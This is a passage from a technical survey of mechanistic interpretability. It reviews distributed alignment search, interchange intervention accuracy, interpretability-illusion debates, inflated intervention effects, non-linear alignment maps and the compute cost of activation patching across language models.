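The strongest early evidence that alignments can pass such tests dates from 2023, when Wu and colleagues studied Alpaca, a seven-billion-parameter version of Meta's LLaMA tuned to follow instructions. They first had to overcome a limitation of distributed alignment search (DAS), which requires the researcher to choose the size of the subspace in advance. Trying every size for an activation vector with 1,024 coordinates would take 1,024 training runs, so in practice researchers try a few and may miss the right one.

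Their method, *Boundless DAS*, learns the size along with the rotation. After the rotation, it takes a weighted mixture of the source's and the base's value for each coordinate. For a single variable whose subspace begins at the first coordinate, the source's weight at coordinate k is approximately

weight(k) = sigmoid((b − k) / β)

where b is a learned boundary, β is a temperature, and the sigmoid function rises smoothly from 0 to 1. With b = 100 and β = 10, coordinate 80 has a weight of 0.88 and coordinate 120 a weight of 0.12. Because the boundary is soft, gradient descent can move it. Training gradually lowers β, and at β = 1 the two weights are practically 1 and 0, which leaves an ordinary subspace of 100 dimensions. In Alpaca, each successfully aligned variable needed only 5–10% of the activation space. Where the search found no alignment, the boundary shrank to zero.

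In the price tagging task, Alpaca is prompted to answer "yes" if an amount lies between two prices, such as $1.30 and $8.55, and "no" otherwise. It is right 85% of the time. Wu and colleagues proposed four algorithms that all solve the task perfectly, so the model's answers alone could not show which one it uses.

| Algorithm | What it stores | Best IIA |
|---|---|---|
| Left boundary | Whether the amount is above the lower price | 0.90 |
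| Left and right boundary | The same, and whether the amount is below the upper price | 0.86 |
| Midpoint distance | The midpoint between the two prices | 0.70 |
| Bracket identity | The two prices together, as one interval | 0.72 |

The two boundary algorithms match the model's accuracy, while the other two score well below it. The difference is even larger relative to random rotations, which score about 0.50 for the boundary algorithms and 0.60 for the others. The two boundary algorithms are compatible, since one describes part of the other.

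Wu and colleagues then tested whether the alignments also worked on changed prompts. They fitted the left-boundary alignment on prompts with the bracket fixed at $5.49 to $8.49, and tested it on prompts with the bracket at $2.51 to $5.51. They tested the two-boundary alignment on prompts with irrelevant text at the beginning and on prompts that asked for "True" or "False" instead of "yes" or "no".

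| Test | Model's accuracy | Best IIA |
|---|---|---|
| Bracket used for fitting | 0.94 | 0.94 |
| New bracket | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Irrelevant text added | 0.84 | 0.83 |
| "True" or "False" | 0.84 | 0.83 |

In all three tests on changed prompts, IIA stayed within one point of the model's accuracy. Each score is the highest across all the layers and token positions tested, so the best location could have differed between tests. But the pattern of scores across locations also stayed much the same, correlating with the original at 0.87 to 0.99. The new answer words changed the pattern mainly in the top layers at the last token, where the model prepares its output.

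On 1,000 prompts that Alpaca got wrong, the two-boundary alignment still reached an IIA of 0.71. Wu and colleagues suggest that the model uses the same mechanism on these prompts and narrowly misses the right answer. But the algorithm always produces the right answer, so it can't explain the model's errors.

A control with random weights shows why transfer tests are useful. In an untrained LLaMA model, which can't do the task, the search found alignments with an IIA of up to 0.69, close to the 0.66 for always giving the most common answer. Their IIA fell to zero on every transfer test. *One mechanism for many mental spaces* (2026) likewise treats transfer between types of prompt as evidence that a subspace isn't just a fit to its training objective.

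The changes to the prompts were mild, though, and left the form of the comparison intact. Wu and colleagues also kept the two prices between $2.50 and $7.50 apart because Alpaca made errors outside that range. Their results are little evidence of what happens to an alignment when the task becomes harder.

### Transfer across grammar, and as a predictor of errors

Moving to a different kind of sentence is a larger change. Boguraev, Potts and Mahowald (2025), in *Causal Interventions Reveal Shared Structure Across English Filler-Gap Constructions*, studied sentences in which a word appears away from its usual place. "I know who the man liked" can end at "liked" because "who" is the verb's object, whereas "I know that the man liked" still needs an object such as "him". The cleft sentence "It was the boy that the man liked" also has a gap after "liked", where the object would usually go.

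Boguraev and colleagues used one-dimensional DAS on three Pythia models with 1.4 to 6.9 billion parameters. For each of seven constructions, they learned a single direction along which to copy the source's value into the base. They then applied each direction to the other constructions and measured how much more likely this made the continuation that suited the source.

The directions transferred far better to other filler–gap constructions than to two controls. One was subject–verb agreement. The other used the same continuations after transitive and intransitive verbs, so the directions probably don't just raise the probability of a full stop. In single-clause sentences, this difference was statistically significant at every word position. Transfer was weaker for embedded questions and restrictive relative clauses, and did not seem to extend across clause boundaries. The models therefore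 seem to share a representation across constructions, but only within limits that a test on one construction would not reveal.

An alignment can also be informative when it fails on new inputs. In *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025) used alignments fitted on ordinary prompts to predict whether a model would answer altered prompts correctly. Their five tasks included IOI and price tagging. The alterations, such as replacing the dollar sign with a lira sign, lowered the model's accuracy.

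Their most successful method inserts the aligned activations from the new prompt into runs on prompts that the model is known to answer correctly. If the model then gives the answer it gave on the new prompt, the aligned variable probably produced that answer, and they predict that the answer is right. If not, something outside the algorithm probably produced it. Across the tasks, this method improved the average area under the ROC curve, which measures how well the predictions rank right answers above wrong ones, by 13.84% over earlier methods. De Varda and colleagues similarly found that models used arithmetic circuits more fully on the problems they solved. A mapping that fails on some new prompts may therefore still accurately describe how the model works when it succeeds.

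### When an alignment holds for only some inputs

Many alignments have an IIA well above chance but well below 1. Pîslar, Magliacane and Geiger (2025) ask how to interpret such a score in *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks*. If 70% of interchange interventions succeed, the algorithm could be mostly right about every input, or right about some inputs and wrong about the rest.

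Pîslar and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 small to add three numbers, X, Y and Z, each from 1 to 10. Up to layer 4, DAS could locate each number separately. By layer 11, it could locate only the total. In the layers between, every hypothesis about an intermediate result was only partly accurate. X + Y fitted better than the other two partial sums, probably because the model processes text from left to right, so its computation at Y can't use Z. They concluded that a single layer represents different quantities for different inputs.

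Their remedy is to assign each input to one of several algorithms. They test an algorithm on every pair of inputs, then collect the largest group they can find in which enough swaps succeed. They repeat this for the remaining inputs and assign whatever is left to a trivial algorithm that computes the answer directly from the inputs. The trivial algorithm is always faithful but doesn't describe the network's intermediate steps. They therefore measure the *strength* of an explanation as the share of inputs it assigns to the other algorithms. Requiring a higher IIA usually lowers the strength.

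When Pîslar and colleagues required every swap to succeed on a Boolean task with 64 possible inputs, single algorithms covered at most half of the inputs. One combination of algorithms covered 75%, and another 88%. When they required an IIA of 0.8, single algorithms covered every input. Combining algorithms can never reduce coverage, because the procedure starts with the inputs that the best single algorithm covers and only adds to them. But it produces a list of inputs instead of a rule, so it doesn't show which algorithm applies to a new input.

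Li, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Bucketing the Good Apples*, extend this approach to new inputs. Their method has four steps:

1. Keep only the inputs on which the model gives the right answer, so that any failure is due to the explanation.
2. Find a candidate alignment with DAS or a similar method.
3. Draw an *interchangeability graph*, in which each input is a point and a line joins two inputs if swaps between them succeed in both directions. Then search for a large group in which at least 98% of the possible lines are present. (A group with all its lines is called a clique, so this is a near-clique.)
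4. Train a classifier to predict from an input's features whether it belongs to that group.

Li and colleagues demonstrated the method on a logic task in which GPT-2 small reads six symbols and must compute "(A and B) or C". A and B are each true when two of the symbols differ, and C is true when another two are the same. They deliberately started with an algorithm that has only one variable, the final answer. DAS found an alignment for this variable at an early token position in layer 7, with an IIA of about 0.78.

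The graph divided the inputs into two groups, depending on whether A and B were both true. The aligned subspace apparently carries only C. If "A and B" is false in both prompts, the answer equals C, so swapping C has the same effect as swapping the answer. If "A and B" is true in both, the answer is "true" whatever C is, so the network's output again matches the algorithm's. The failures come from pairs with one prompt in each group. Suppose A and B are true in the base, while A, B and C are all false in the source. After the swap, the algorithm's answer is "false", but the network still has A and B from the base and answers "true".

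If A, B and C are each true half the time, 62.5% of random pairs fall within one group. A subspace carrying exactly C always agrees with the algorithm on these pairs and agrees on half of the rest, for a total of 81%. The score of 0.78 thus comes from a subspace that represents a different variable from the one in the hypothesis.

Li and colleagues also used the division to improve the hypothesis. They added "A and B" as a variable, and DAS located it almost perfectly at a later token position. A second round of the procedure then separated A from B. They conclude that the network computes "(A and B) or C" rather than the logically equivalent "(A or C) and (B or C)". Classifiers based on the truth values of A, B and C, or on sparse autoencoder features, correctly predicted which group unseen inputs belonged to.

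### Three mechanisms for entity binding

Earlier studies of entity binding in pretrained models, mostly using lists of two or three items, concluded that a model finds the answer by its position in the list. *Mixing Mechanisms* (Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger, 2025) tested this on lists of 20 items.

They designed pairs of prompts for which different mechanisms would produce different answers. In one example, the original prompt states that Ann loves ale, Joe loves jam, Pete loves pie and Tim loves tea, and asks what Tim loves. The counterfactual prompt states that Joe loves ale, Ann loves pie, Pete loves jam and Tim loves tea, and asks what Ann loves. They copied the whole residual-stream vector at the last token from the counterfactual run into the original run, at the layer just before the model retrieves its answer.

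| Mechanism | What the copied vector specifies | Predicted answer |
|---|---|---|
| Positional | The second item in the list | Jam |
| Lexical | The item that contains "Ann" | Ale |
| Reflexive | A pointer to the word "pie" | Pie |

In Gemma-2 2B, position controlled the answer at the two ends of the list but accounted for only about 20% of the model's behaviour in the middle. There the model relied more on the other two mechanisms, mainly the lexical one when the question asked for the last word of an item and the reflexive one when it asked for the first. This is because a token can't attend to later tokens. When the model processes "Tim" in "Tim loves tea", "tea" hasn't appeared, so the model can't link "Tim" to "tea" at that point. To answer "Who loves tea?", it needs a direct pointer to "Tim".

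A copied pointer to "pie" could be hard to distinguish from a copied answer of "pie", so Gur-Arieh and colleagues used counterfactual prompts whose answer did not appear in the original prompt. The model did not give that answer, as expected if the vector contains a pointer with nothing to point to. When they copied the vector one layer later, after retrieval, the model gave the counterfactual answer.

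They then combined the mechanisms in one formula for the score of each item i:

score(i) = w_pos · N(i; p, σ²) + w_lex · [i = l] + w_ref · [i = r]

Here p, l and r are the items that the positional, lexical and reflexive mechanisms select. N is a bell curve around p with width σ, and each square bracket equals 1 if the statement inside is true and 0 otherwise. Both σ and the weights for l and r depend on the position. The positional signal is therefore blurred and often points to neighbouring items, while the lexical and reflexive signals each point to a single item.

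Gur-Arieh and colleagues fitted the formula to part of their intervention results and tested it on the rest. Its predictions had an average similarity of 0.95 to the model's probabilities, on a scale from 0 to 1. The older account, which uses only an exact position, scored 0.44, lower than the 0.50 scored by giving every item the same probability. When they allowed the position to be blurred, position alone scored 0.69 to 0.84, depending on which word the question asked for.

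The three mechanisms appeared in all nine Gemma, Llama and Qwen models tested, which had 2 to 72 billion parameters, and in all ten binding tasks tested on two of those models. They also persisted when filler sentences separated the items, but their relative strengths changed as the text grew longer. With 10,000 tokens of filler, the lexical mechanism was weaker, and the positional signal almost disappeared from the first half of the list, except for the first item. A formula fitted on short prompts would therefore need new weights for long ones, even though the mechanisms are the same.

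Li and colleagues later used their graph to recover the difference between the ends and the middle of a list. They tested the purely positional account in Gemma-2 2B on lists of ten items, and swaps succeeded in both directions for only 24% of pairs. The near-clique consisted mainly of questions about the first three items and the last one. When a classifier selected prompts by the position of the item, IIA within the selected group was 90%, or 98% with sparse autoencoder features. Among the circuits that Rai and colleagues compared, most of those from other positions also failed on the last item.

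The method is less convincing on factual recall. Li and colleagues trained a subspace in Llama-3.1 8B to carry the language spoken in a city, without affecting what the model says about the city's country, continent or time zone. IIA on held-out prompts was 14.3%. The graph contained one group of English-speaking cities and one of Spanish-speaking cities, each with an IIA of about 98%, but swaps among the remaining cities mostly failed. They conclude that the subspace distinguishes a few large languages and does not represent language in general.

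But the 98% is weak evidence even for that. If both cities are English-speaking, the algorithm predicts "English" after the swap, and the model would output "English" even if the swap had no effect, so the subspace might carry no usable information about language. The entity-binding group does not have this problem, because it includes four positions and a swap between two of them must change the answer. A high IIA within a group counts as support only if the group contains inputs with different values of the variable.

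### A search that found no carry

A low score on new inputs can also mean that the search never found a working alignment. In *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models*, Dalton (2026) searched two versions of the open model Olmo-3-7B-Instruct for the carry in four-digit addition. One version was taken after supervised fine-tuning and the other after all training, including reinforcement learning.

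Dalton paired addition problems so that swapping the carry should change exactly one digit of the answer. For example, 2312 + 1423 = 3735 has no carry into the tens column, while 5647 + 2128 = 7775 has a carry of 1. Giving the first sum the carry from the second should change its answer to 3745. Dalton trained Boundless DAS on 1,024 such pairs, used 256 more to choose among layers, token positions and training runs, and tested the chosen alignment on 64 held-out pairs.

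| | After supervised fine-tuning | Fully trained |
|---|---|---|
| Right answer after the swap, tuning pairs | 3.1% | 9.4% |
| Right answer after the swap, held-out pairs | 1.6% | 12.5% |
| All other digits unchanged, held-out pairs | 62.5% | 90.3% |

The held-out figures amount to one pair and eight pairs out of 64. Scores on the tuning pairs were just as low, and the fully trained model did slightly better on the held-out pairs. Dalton therefore had no successful alignment to test for transfer, so the low held-out scores don't show a failure to generalise. The learned subspaces also took up about half of the activation space, compared with 5–10% for the successful alignments in Alpaca.

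Other interventions did not control the carry either. A linear classifier could predict the incoming carry from the activations at the end of the prompt with 71–74% accuracy, compared with 57% for always guessing the more common value. But pushing the activations along the classifier's direction had no more effect on the answer than pushing them in random directions. Replacing the activations of eight whole tokens at layer 27 did not produce the expected answer on any of 64 test pairs.

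Dalton suggests that the model may spread the carry over many tokens and layers or represent it nonlinearly. The failure could also come from the choice of location, the alignment's training, or the assumption that the model uses a carry at all. The alignment search covered only four of the model's 32 layers. Mueller and colleagues had modest success locating a carry variable in Llama-3.1 8B, so the negative result may be specific to this model or to sums the model works out in writing.

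## Can the search itself produce a good alignment score?

Dalton's search found no working alignment for the carry. A search can also make the opposite error and find a high-scoring alignment in a part of the network that the model doesn't use for the variable. DAS adjusts a subspace until the patched model gives the desired answers, even if the unpatched model produces its answers differently.

### A direction that works without carrying the signal

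Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, demonstrate the problem with a network that has three hidden units and simply copies its input x to its output:

h₁ = x, h₂ = 0, h₃ = x

output = 0·h₁ + 2·h₂ + 1·h₃

The unit h₁ varies with the input but is disconnected from the output. h₂ is connected to the output but dormant, because it is 0 for every input. Only h₃ passes the input's value to the output. Suppose the base input is 1 and the source input is 5, so that the hidden values are (1, 0, 1) and (5, 0, 5).

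| What the researcher patches | Hidden values afterwards | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| h₁ | (5, 0, 1) | 1 |
| h₂ | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| h₃ | (1, 0, 5) | 5 |
| The direction h₁ + h₂ | (3, 2, 1) | 5 |

For the last row, the direction is the unit vector (1, 1, 0)/√2. The base has a value of 1/√2 along this direction and the source has 5/√2, so the patch moves the hidden values by 4/√2 along it, which adds (2, 2, 0). The difference along this direction comes entirely from h₁, but the patch divides it equally between h₁ and h₂. This gives h₂ a value of 2, which no input can produce. Because h₂ has an output weight of 2, it supplies the missing 4 in the output, so the direction does as well as h₃ when judged by the output alone.

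Makelov and colleagues expect such directions to be common in MLP blocks. In GPT-2 small, each block computes 3,072 hidden activations and reduces them to the 768 numbers it adds to the residual stream, so at least three quarters of the dimensions of its hidden space have no effect on later computation. The activations will still vary with the input along some of these dimensions.

They tested this on IOI, using pairs of prompts that differ only in the order of the two names. A patch that swaps the position signal of GPT-2 small's S-inhibition heads should make the model give the repeated name. DAS learned one direction in the hidden activations of the layer 8 MLP, which contributes almost nothing to the IOI circuit, and another in the residual stream just after that layer. The table shows how much each patch lowered the logit difference between the right and the wrong name, and how often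 the model then gave the wrong one. A drop of more than 100% means that the wrong name has the higher logit on average.

| What the researcher patches | Drop in logit difference | Wrong name given |
|---|---|---|
| Whole MLP block | −8% | 0.0% |
| DAS direction in the MLP block | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same, without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| DAS direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
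| The same, without the part that the name movers don't read | 127.5% | 63.1% |

Patching the whole MLP block made the model slightly more confident in the right name, but patching one direction inside the block removed almost half of the model's preference for that name. Most of this effect disappeared without the direction's disconnected part, which can't influence the output by itself. The direction in the residual stream kept most of its effect in the same test. It was also similar (cosine similarity 0.78) to the direction to which the name movers' attention is most sensitive. Makelov and colleagues conclude that DAS found the model's own position signal in the residual stream but created a new pathway in the MLP block.

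Dormant pathways may also explain an earlier finding that ROME, which changes a stored fact by altering one MLP weight matrix, works even in layers where the fact doesn't seem to be stored. Makelov and colleagues show that a ROME edit is approximately equivalent to an intervention along a single direction. When they removed the disconnected part of that direction, the intervention had practically no effect. An edit could therefore succeed by activating a dormant pathway, even if the layer doesn't hold the fact.

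### The reply from the developers of DAS

The group that developed DAS rejects the word "illusion". In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) argue that later layers ignore many of the ways activations vary with the input, so even a genuine representation will usually have a disconnected part.

They test h₃, which both sides agree carries the signal in the small network, by removing its disconnected part. The direction of h₃, (0, 0, 1), is the sum of (0, −0.4, 0.8), which has no effect on the output, and (0, 0.4, 0.2). Patching with only the second vector gives an output of 1.8 instead of 5, so the test would wrongly reject h₃.

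This result depends on leaving the vector (0, 0.4, 0.2) at its reduced length. If we rescale it to unit length, as in the code that Makelov and colleagues used, the patch gives 5 and h₃ passes. The arithmetic shows that rescaling makes the loss smaller, although Wu and colleagues state in a footnote that it would make the loss larger. The rescaled test doesn't settle the matter either, because the direction h₁ + h₂ also passes. This network's output depends on only one direction of the hidden values, so the test reduces every candidate to that same direction. An MLP block in GPT-2 small has 768 such directions, which makes the test more informative there.

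Makelov and colleagues themselves call the distinction artificial in the small network, since rotating its hidden layer gives h₁ + h₂ the role of h₃. But they argue that a similar redescription of a real model would have to mix activations from different components.

Wu and colleagues also think the evidence from real models is weak. GPT-2 small solves 91.6% of the IOI prompts, so they take an interchange accuracy of 4% to mean that the search found nothing. A large drop in logit difference may not change any answers. If the probability of the right name falls from 0.505 to 0.5025, the logit difference drops by about 50%, but the model still gives the same name. Makelov and colleagues defend their measure by arguing that several components often share a signal, so three components with an effect of this size could together reverse the answer.

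Wu and colleagues also object to the experiments on factual recall, in which Makelov and colleagues trained a separate direction for each pair of facts. A direction trained to turn "Paris" into "Rome" for one pair of landmarks only has to reproduce the source's answer, and will probably not work for any other pair. Wu and colleagues would instead train a direction on many facts and test it on new ones.

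The two groups' measurements agree closely. In their own IOI experiment, Wu and colleagues reached an IIA of 70% in the residual stream and 4% in the MLP block. The groups disagree about what a learned effect means when the whole component has no effect. Wu and colleagues would treat a well-supported case as evidence of hidden causal structure. Atticus Geiger, who co-wrote the reply, later became a co-author of the original paper's conference version, Makelov, Lange and colleagues (2024).

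### How the training objective inflates an effect

A learned direction can also have a larger effect than the whole state that contains it, as it did in the residual stream (140.7% against 123.6%). *Whose Effect Is It?* (Tanyel and Ayvaz, 2026) examines whether this excess comes from the network or from the search, using whole-state patching as the reference. Whole-state patching copies the entire activation vector from the source run and involves no training, so the network itself produces its effect.

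Let Δ be the difference between the source and base activations, and w the gradient of the output with respect to the activations. To a first approximation, patching along a unit vector d changes the output by

effect(d) = (w · d)(d · Δ)

and patching the whole state changes it by w · Δ. The effects of any complete set of perpendicular directions add up to the effect of the whole. One direction can therefore exceed the whole only if the remaining directions together push the output back.

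The formula is exact for the small network above because that network is linear. With inputs 1 and 5, Δ is (4, 0, 4) and w is (0, 2, 1), and patching the whole state changes the output by 4. But patching along (0.44, 0.55, 0.71), which lies halfway between the directions of Δ and w, changes it by 8.3. The output becomes 9.3, far above the 5 that the source input gives.

Tanyel and Ayvaz prove a limit on this excess and checked their first-order results with the proof checker Lean. If θ is the angle between Δ and w, and is less than 90°, the largest possible effect of a single direction is

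½(1 + 1/cos θ)

times the effect of the whole state. In the small network, θ is about 72° and the factor is 2.1. At 90°, whole-state patching has no effect, but a learned direction still can, as in the case that Makelov and colleagues describe.

DAS usually learns by minimising cross-entropy, which keeps falling as the desired answer becomes more probable. This rewards directions with a larger effect than the network's own. To measure the consequences, Tanyel and Ayvaz trained single directions on 90 tasks in fourteen models with 124 million to 32 billion parameters. They began at the last state before the output, where patching the whole state has exactly the same effect as replacing the whole input.

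With cross-entropy, the learned direction had a significantly larger effect than the whole state in 1,103 of 1,168 combinations of task and model. The median effect was 1.6 to 3.0 times that of the whole state, depending on the model. Training from the same starting directions with a loss that penalised any departure from the whole-state effect typically gave an effect within 3% of it. On tasks with two possible answers, the median angle was 79.7°, which allows an effect about 3.3 times that of the whole state. The angle alone, measured before training, typically predicted the largest effect found to within 2–6%.

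Tanyel and Ayvaz compared patching a learned direction with patching the whole state at 18,221 sites inside six small models. Each site was one region of a sentence at one layer. Patching the learned direction had the larger effect at 16,489 sites. At 4,300 sites, it changed the output even though patching the whole state had no significant positive effect, either alone or together with one other region. Most of these changes were small, with a median of 4% of the effect of replacing the input.

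Much of the excess arises because patching along the learned direction makes later tokens attend more to the patched site. In a film review given to Qwen2.5-0.5B, patching the whole state at the verb "cherished" in layer 10 produced about 10% of the effect of replacing the input, whereas patching along the DAS direction produced 86%. Holding all later attention weights at their original values reduced the DAS figure to 9%. Across all sites, holding these weights fixed removed 58% of the excess but only 10% of the effect of whole-state patching.

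On CausalGym, a benchmark of 29 grammatical tasks, DAS scores a median of two to three times as high as whole-state patching. An error in the released code affected 19 of the tasks, but on the other ten, DAS still beat whole-state patching in all 90 combinations of task and model size, while the other methods did so in only 76 of 600. Tanyel and Ayvaz attribute DAS's lead to its objective and find no sign that it locates the variables better.

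IIA only partly avoids the problem. It counts right answers, so DAS can't score higher than whole-state patching when whole-state patching already produces the right answer on every pair. Otherwise, inflation can raise IIA too. At the last state, DAS was significantly more accurate than whole-state patching in 555 of the 1,103 inflated cases.

A direction with an inflated effect may still be correct. The effect of the residual-stream direction for IOI is inflated, but Makelov and colleagues have independent evidence that the name movers read that direction. The theory is also only approximate inside the network, where learned directions exceeded the predicted maximum at 4,894 sites, mostly through changes in attention.

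### What a flexible alignment map can do

DAS can only rotate the activations. The definition of causal abstraction permits any invertible map, and Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that this makes it far too permissive. For any algorithm and any network that meet five conditions, some alignment map passes every interchange intervention. The conditions are:

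- The possible inputs can be listed one by one, as strings of text can.
- No layer loses information, so different inputs always have different activations.
- At every layer, each possible answer has some activations that lead to it.
- The network has enough neurons, in the right order, to give every variable of the algorithm one of its own, with at least one left over in each layer.
- The network gives the right answer on every input.

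Sutter and colleagues consider these conditions reasonable for language models. They prove that, ignoring rounding, the second holds for randomly initialised transformers with probability 1, but acknowledge that the third can fail in theory.

The addition example shows the idea behind the proof. Each sum has its own activation vector, so a sufficiently flexible map can identify the sum from its vector, compute the carry and store it in a separate coordinate. The other coordinates still identify the sum. If a swap gives 17 + 25 a carry of 0, the algorithm outputs 32. The third condition guarantees that some activation vector makes the network's remaining layers output 32 too, and the map can send "17 + 25 with a carry of 0" to that vector when it converts back to the network's activations. If the map treats every other combination the same way, the network's output will match the algorithm's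 on every swap, even though the map computes the carry and the network may never do so.

Experiments confirmed that gradient descent can find such maps. Sutter and colleagues used a reversible neural network as the alignment map and tested Pythia models with 31 to 410 million parameters on IOI. The algorithm had one variable, which recorded the order of the names. In randomly initialised models of every size, the map reached an IIA of 100% on held-out prompts. The theorem doesn't cover this result, because it applies only to networks that solve the task, and these models can't do IOI.

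The flexible map also removed differences that appeared with linear maps. In the 410-million-parameter model, an eight-layer map gave a nearly perfect IIA throughout training, although the model only began to learn the task after about 3,000 steps. The IIA of a linear map rose roughly in step with the model's accuracy. In a small network that judges whether two pairs of objects match, the comparisons within each pair had seemed easier to find in early layers with linear maps, but were equally easy to find in every layer with flexible maps. For one algorithm, which has a variable that copies the first object, IIA stayed near 50% with all the maps, probably because the flexible one was too small.

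The theorem doesn't apply to linear maps because a rotation applies the same transformation to every input and preserves all distances and angles. It can't be used to compute the algorithm's result for a particular input and place it wherever it is needed. But a search limited to linear maps assumes that the network stores each variable in a linear subspace. Sutter and colleagues cite evidence that some networks, such as recurrent networks that store sequences, encode information in other ways. If a variable is encoded non-linearly, a linear search may miss it and give the same low score as if the variable were absent. But a researcher who allows non-linear maps has no principled way to decide how complex they may be. Sutter and colleagues call this the *non-linear representation dilemma*. The same problem arose with probes, classifiers that read information from activations, and was never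 resolved.

Some doubt remains even when the map is restricted to rotations, because the excess that Tanyel and Ayvaz measured came from linear maps. Sutter and colleagues also found that the IIA of linear maps was sometimes higher than the model's accuracy.

The theorem shows only that a suitable map exists. Constructing it requires complete knowledge of the network and the inputs, which Sutter and colleagues compare to extreme overfitting. The theorem does not establish whether a map learned from limited data will work on new inputs. When they trained an IOI map on one set of names and tested it on entirely different names, IIA was low. They therefore suggest making generalisation part of causal abstraction, to distinguish an explanation from a memorised pattern.

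### Activations the network never produces

The direction h₁ + h₂ works by giving h₂ a value it never normally has. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* treats this as one case of a wider problem, in which interventions create activations outside the network's natural range. Suppose the natural activations fill a disc of radius 1 around the origin. Combining the first coordinate of (1, 0) with the second coordinate of (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which is outside the disc, 1.41 from the centre. With enough swaps, this must happen for any shape except a box aligned with the coordinates. The researchers also measured divergence in practice for DAS, sparse autoencoders, and patches that add the average difference between two classes.

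Some divergence is harmless because later layers are insensitive to the direction in which an activation has moved, or respond only to the sign of a value that has changed in size. But whether it is harmless depends on the claim being made, since a change that cancels out across a whole layer may still alter individual steps within it.

Divergence is harmful when it activates a pathway that natural inputs leave inactive. The study gives an example with three hidden units, each of which outputs 0 unless its input is positive. The network chooses class A if their outputs sum to more than 0. Natural inputs of class A activate the first or second unit, those of class B activate none, and neither class activates the third. One input of class B has the activation (0, 0, 1, 0). Adding the average difference between the classes, (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5), gives (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5). The third unit adds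 the first two numbers and subtracts the last two, so its input is 0.5 + 0.5 − 1 + 0.5 = 0.5, while the other two units still output 0. The network now chooses class A, as the researcher hoped, but only because of a unit that plays no part in recognising class A. Moving the patched activation to the nearest point between natural examples of class A returns the third unit's output to 0, and the network no longer chooses A.

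Such a pathway can also have effects that the test doesn't reveal. An extended version of this network has an additional input that represents the context. The patched network chooses class A in some contexts and an unrelated class C in others, including contexts where the unpatched network would never choose C. An evaluation limited to the first group of contexts would miss the choice of C.

To reduce divergence, the researchers add a term called the *counterfactual latent loss* to the DAS training objective. If a swap should produce an activation with a carry of 0 and certain other values, this term penalises the patched activation for differing from the average of natural activations with exactly those values. In a reproduction of the Alpaca experiment, a small weight on this term reduced divergence without lowering IIA.

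They then tested whether less divergence helps an alignment work on new data. They generated artificial activations for ten classes, split the classes into a densely spaced group and a sparsely spaced group, and trained an alignment on one group and tested it on the other. A version of the new loss applied only to the aligned subspaces gave a higher IIA than the usual DAS loss. Across 30 results, greater divergence during training was associated with lower IIA on the other group and accounted for 73% of its variation. This supports a link between divergence and poor generalisation, but only in a simulation whose relevant dimensions the researchers had chosen. They also warn that keeping patched activations close to natural ones lowers the risk of hidden pathways but does not rule them out.

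### Controls for a learned alignment

One control is to repeat the search on a network with random weights. Makelov and colleagues replaced the weights of the MLP block in their IOI experiment with random numbers and found a direction with a stronger effect than the one found with the trained weights. So finding a direction that works in that block isn't evidence that training put a position signal there. The control must use the same kind of map and the same amount of data, because a random network's score depends on both. It gives a baseline for the method, but it doesn't show whether a trained network uses a particular site.

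Held-out inputs expose memorisation if they differ enough from the training inputs. Flexible maps in random Pythia models still worked on new prompts with familiar names, while a flexible map on the same task failed on new names. The random-network alignments in the Alpaca study likewise failed when the prompts changed. But Makelov and colleagues' MLP direction still had its effect when they tested it with new names, objects, places and sentence templates. Tanyel and Ayvaz also found inflated effects on IOI templates not used in training, in all 13 models they counted, although changing the template removed the inflation on some other tasks. New inputs will not reveal a dormant pathway if the patch activates it on every input.

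Whole-state patching can reveal this problem by providing a reference at the same site. It would have raised doubts about the MLP direction, because patching that direction lowered the logit difference by 46.7%, while patching the whole block slightly raised it. Tanyel and Ayvaz recommend reporting every learned effect as a multiple of the whole-state effect and attributing any excess to the training objective. If the whole state has no effect, even when patched together with another region of the same layer, they advise against treating a learned effect as evidence that the network uses the site. They also recommend repeating the patch with attention frozen.

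This control has gaps too. In the three-unit network, the direction h₁ + h₂ has exactly the same effect as the whole state, so comparing the sizes of the two effects would not expose it. The comparison is also less useful when the two inputs differ in more than the variable under study. In the addition example, replacing the whole state would transfer the source's digits along with its carry, so the result can't show how large the effect of the carry alone should be. When the inputs differ only in that variable, the check needs at most five patched runs per test pair at each site, and no training.

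## How much does an intervention cost, and how does the cost grow with the model?

Five patched runs at one site take little computation, but a researcher who doesn't know where to look has to test every site in the model. Larger models have more sites and need more computation per run, so the computation needed for a complete search grows much faster than the model.

### Counting the runs

Patching each of k components on n prompts takes about nk forward passes (runs of the model on a prompt), plus a few to record the activations. The compute for a forward pass is roughly proportional to the number of parameters. GPT-2 small has 156 components, so testing all of them on 500 prompts takes 78,000 passes. Llama-3.1 8B has 1,056 components and about 65 times as many parameters, so the same experiment takes about 440 times as much compute.

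The number of edges grows faster than the number of components. A head's query, key and value can each receive input from every component in earlier layers. On average, about half of the model's heads are in layers before a given head, so the number of edges is roughly 3 × ½ = 1.5 times the square of the number of heads. The exact counts for four models in *Query Circuits* (Wu and Barez, 2026) fit this rule.

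| Model | Parameters | Attention heads | Edges |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 0.12 billion | 144 | 32,491 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 1.2 billion | 512 | 386,713 |
| GPT-2 XL | 1.5 billion | 1,200 | 2,235,025 |
| Llama-3-8B | 8 billion | 1,024 | 1,592,881 |

GPT-2 XL has more edges than Llama-3-8B, despite having less than a fifth of its parameters, because it has more heads. Llama-3-8B, which has the same architecture as Llama-3.1 8B, has 49 times as many edges as GPT-2 small. With each pass costing 65 times as much, an exhaustive search over its edges is about 3,200 times as expensive. (Llama's heads share keys and values in groups of four. Counting each shared key and value only once would give about 806,000 edges and halve this ratio.)

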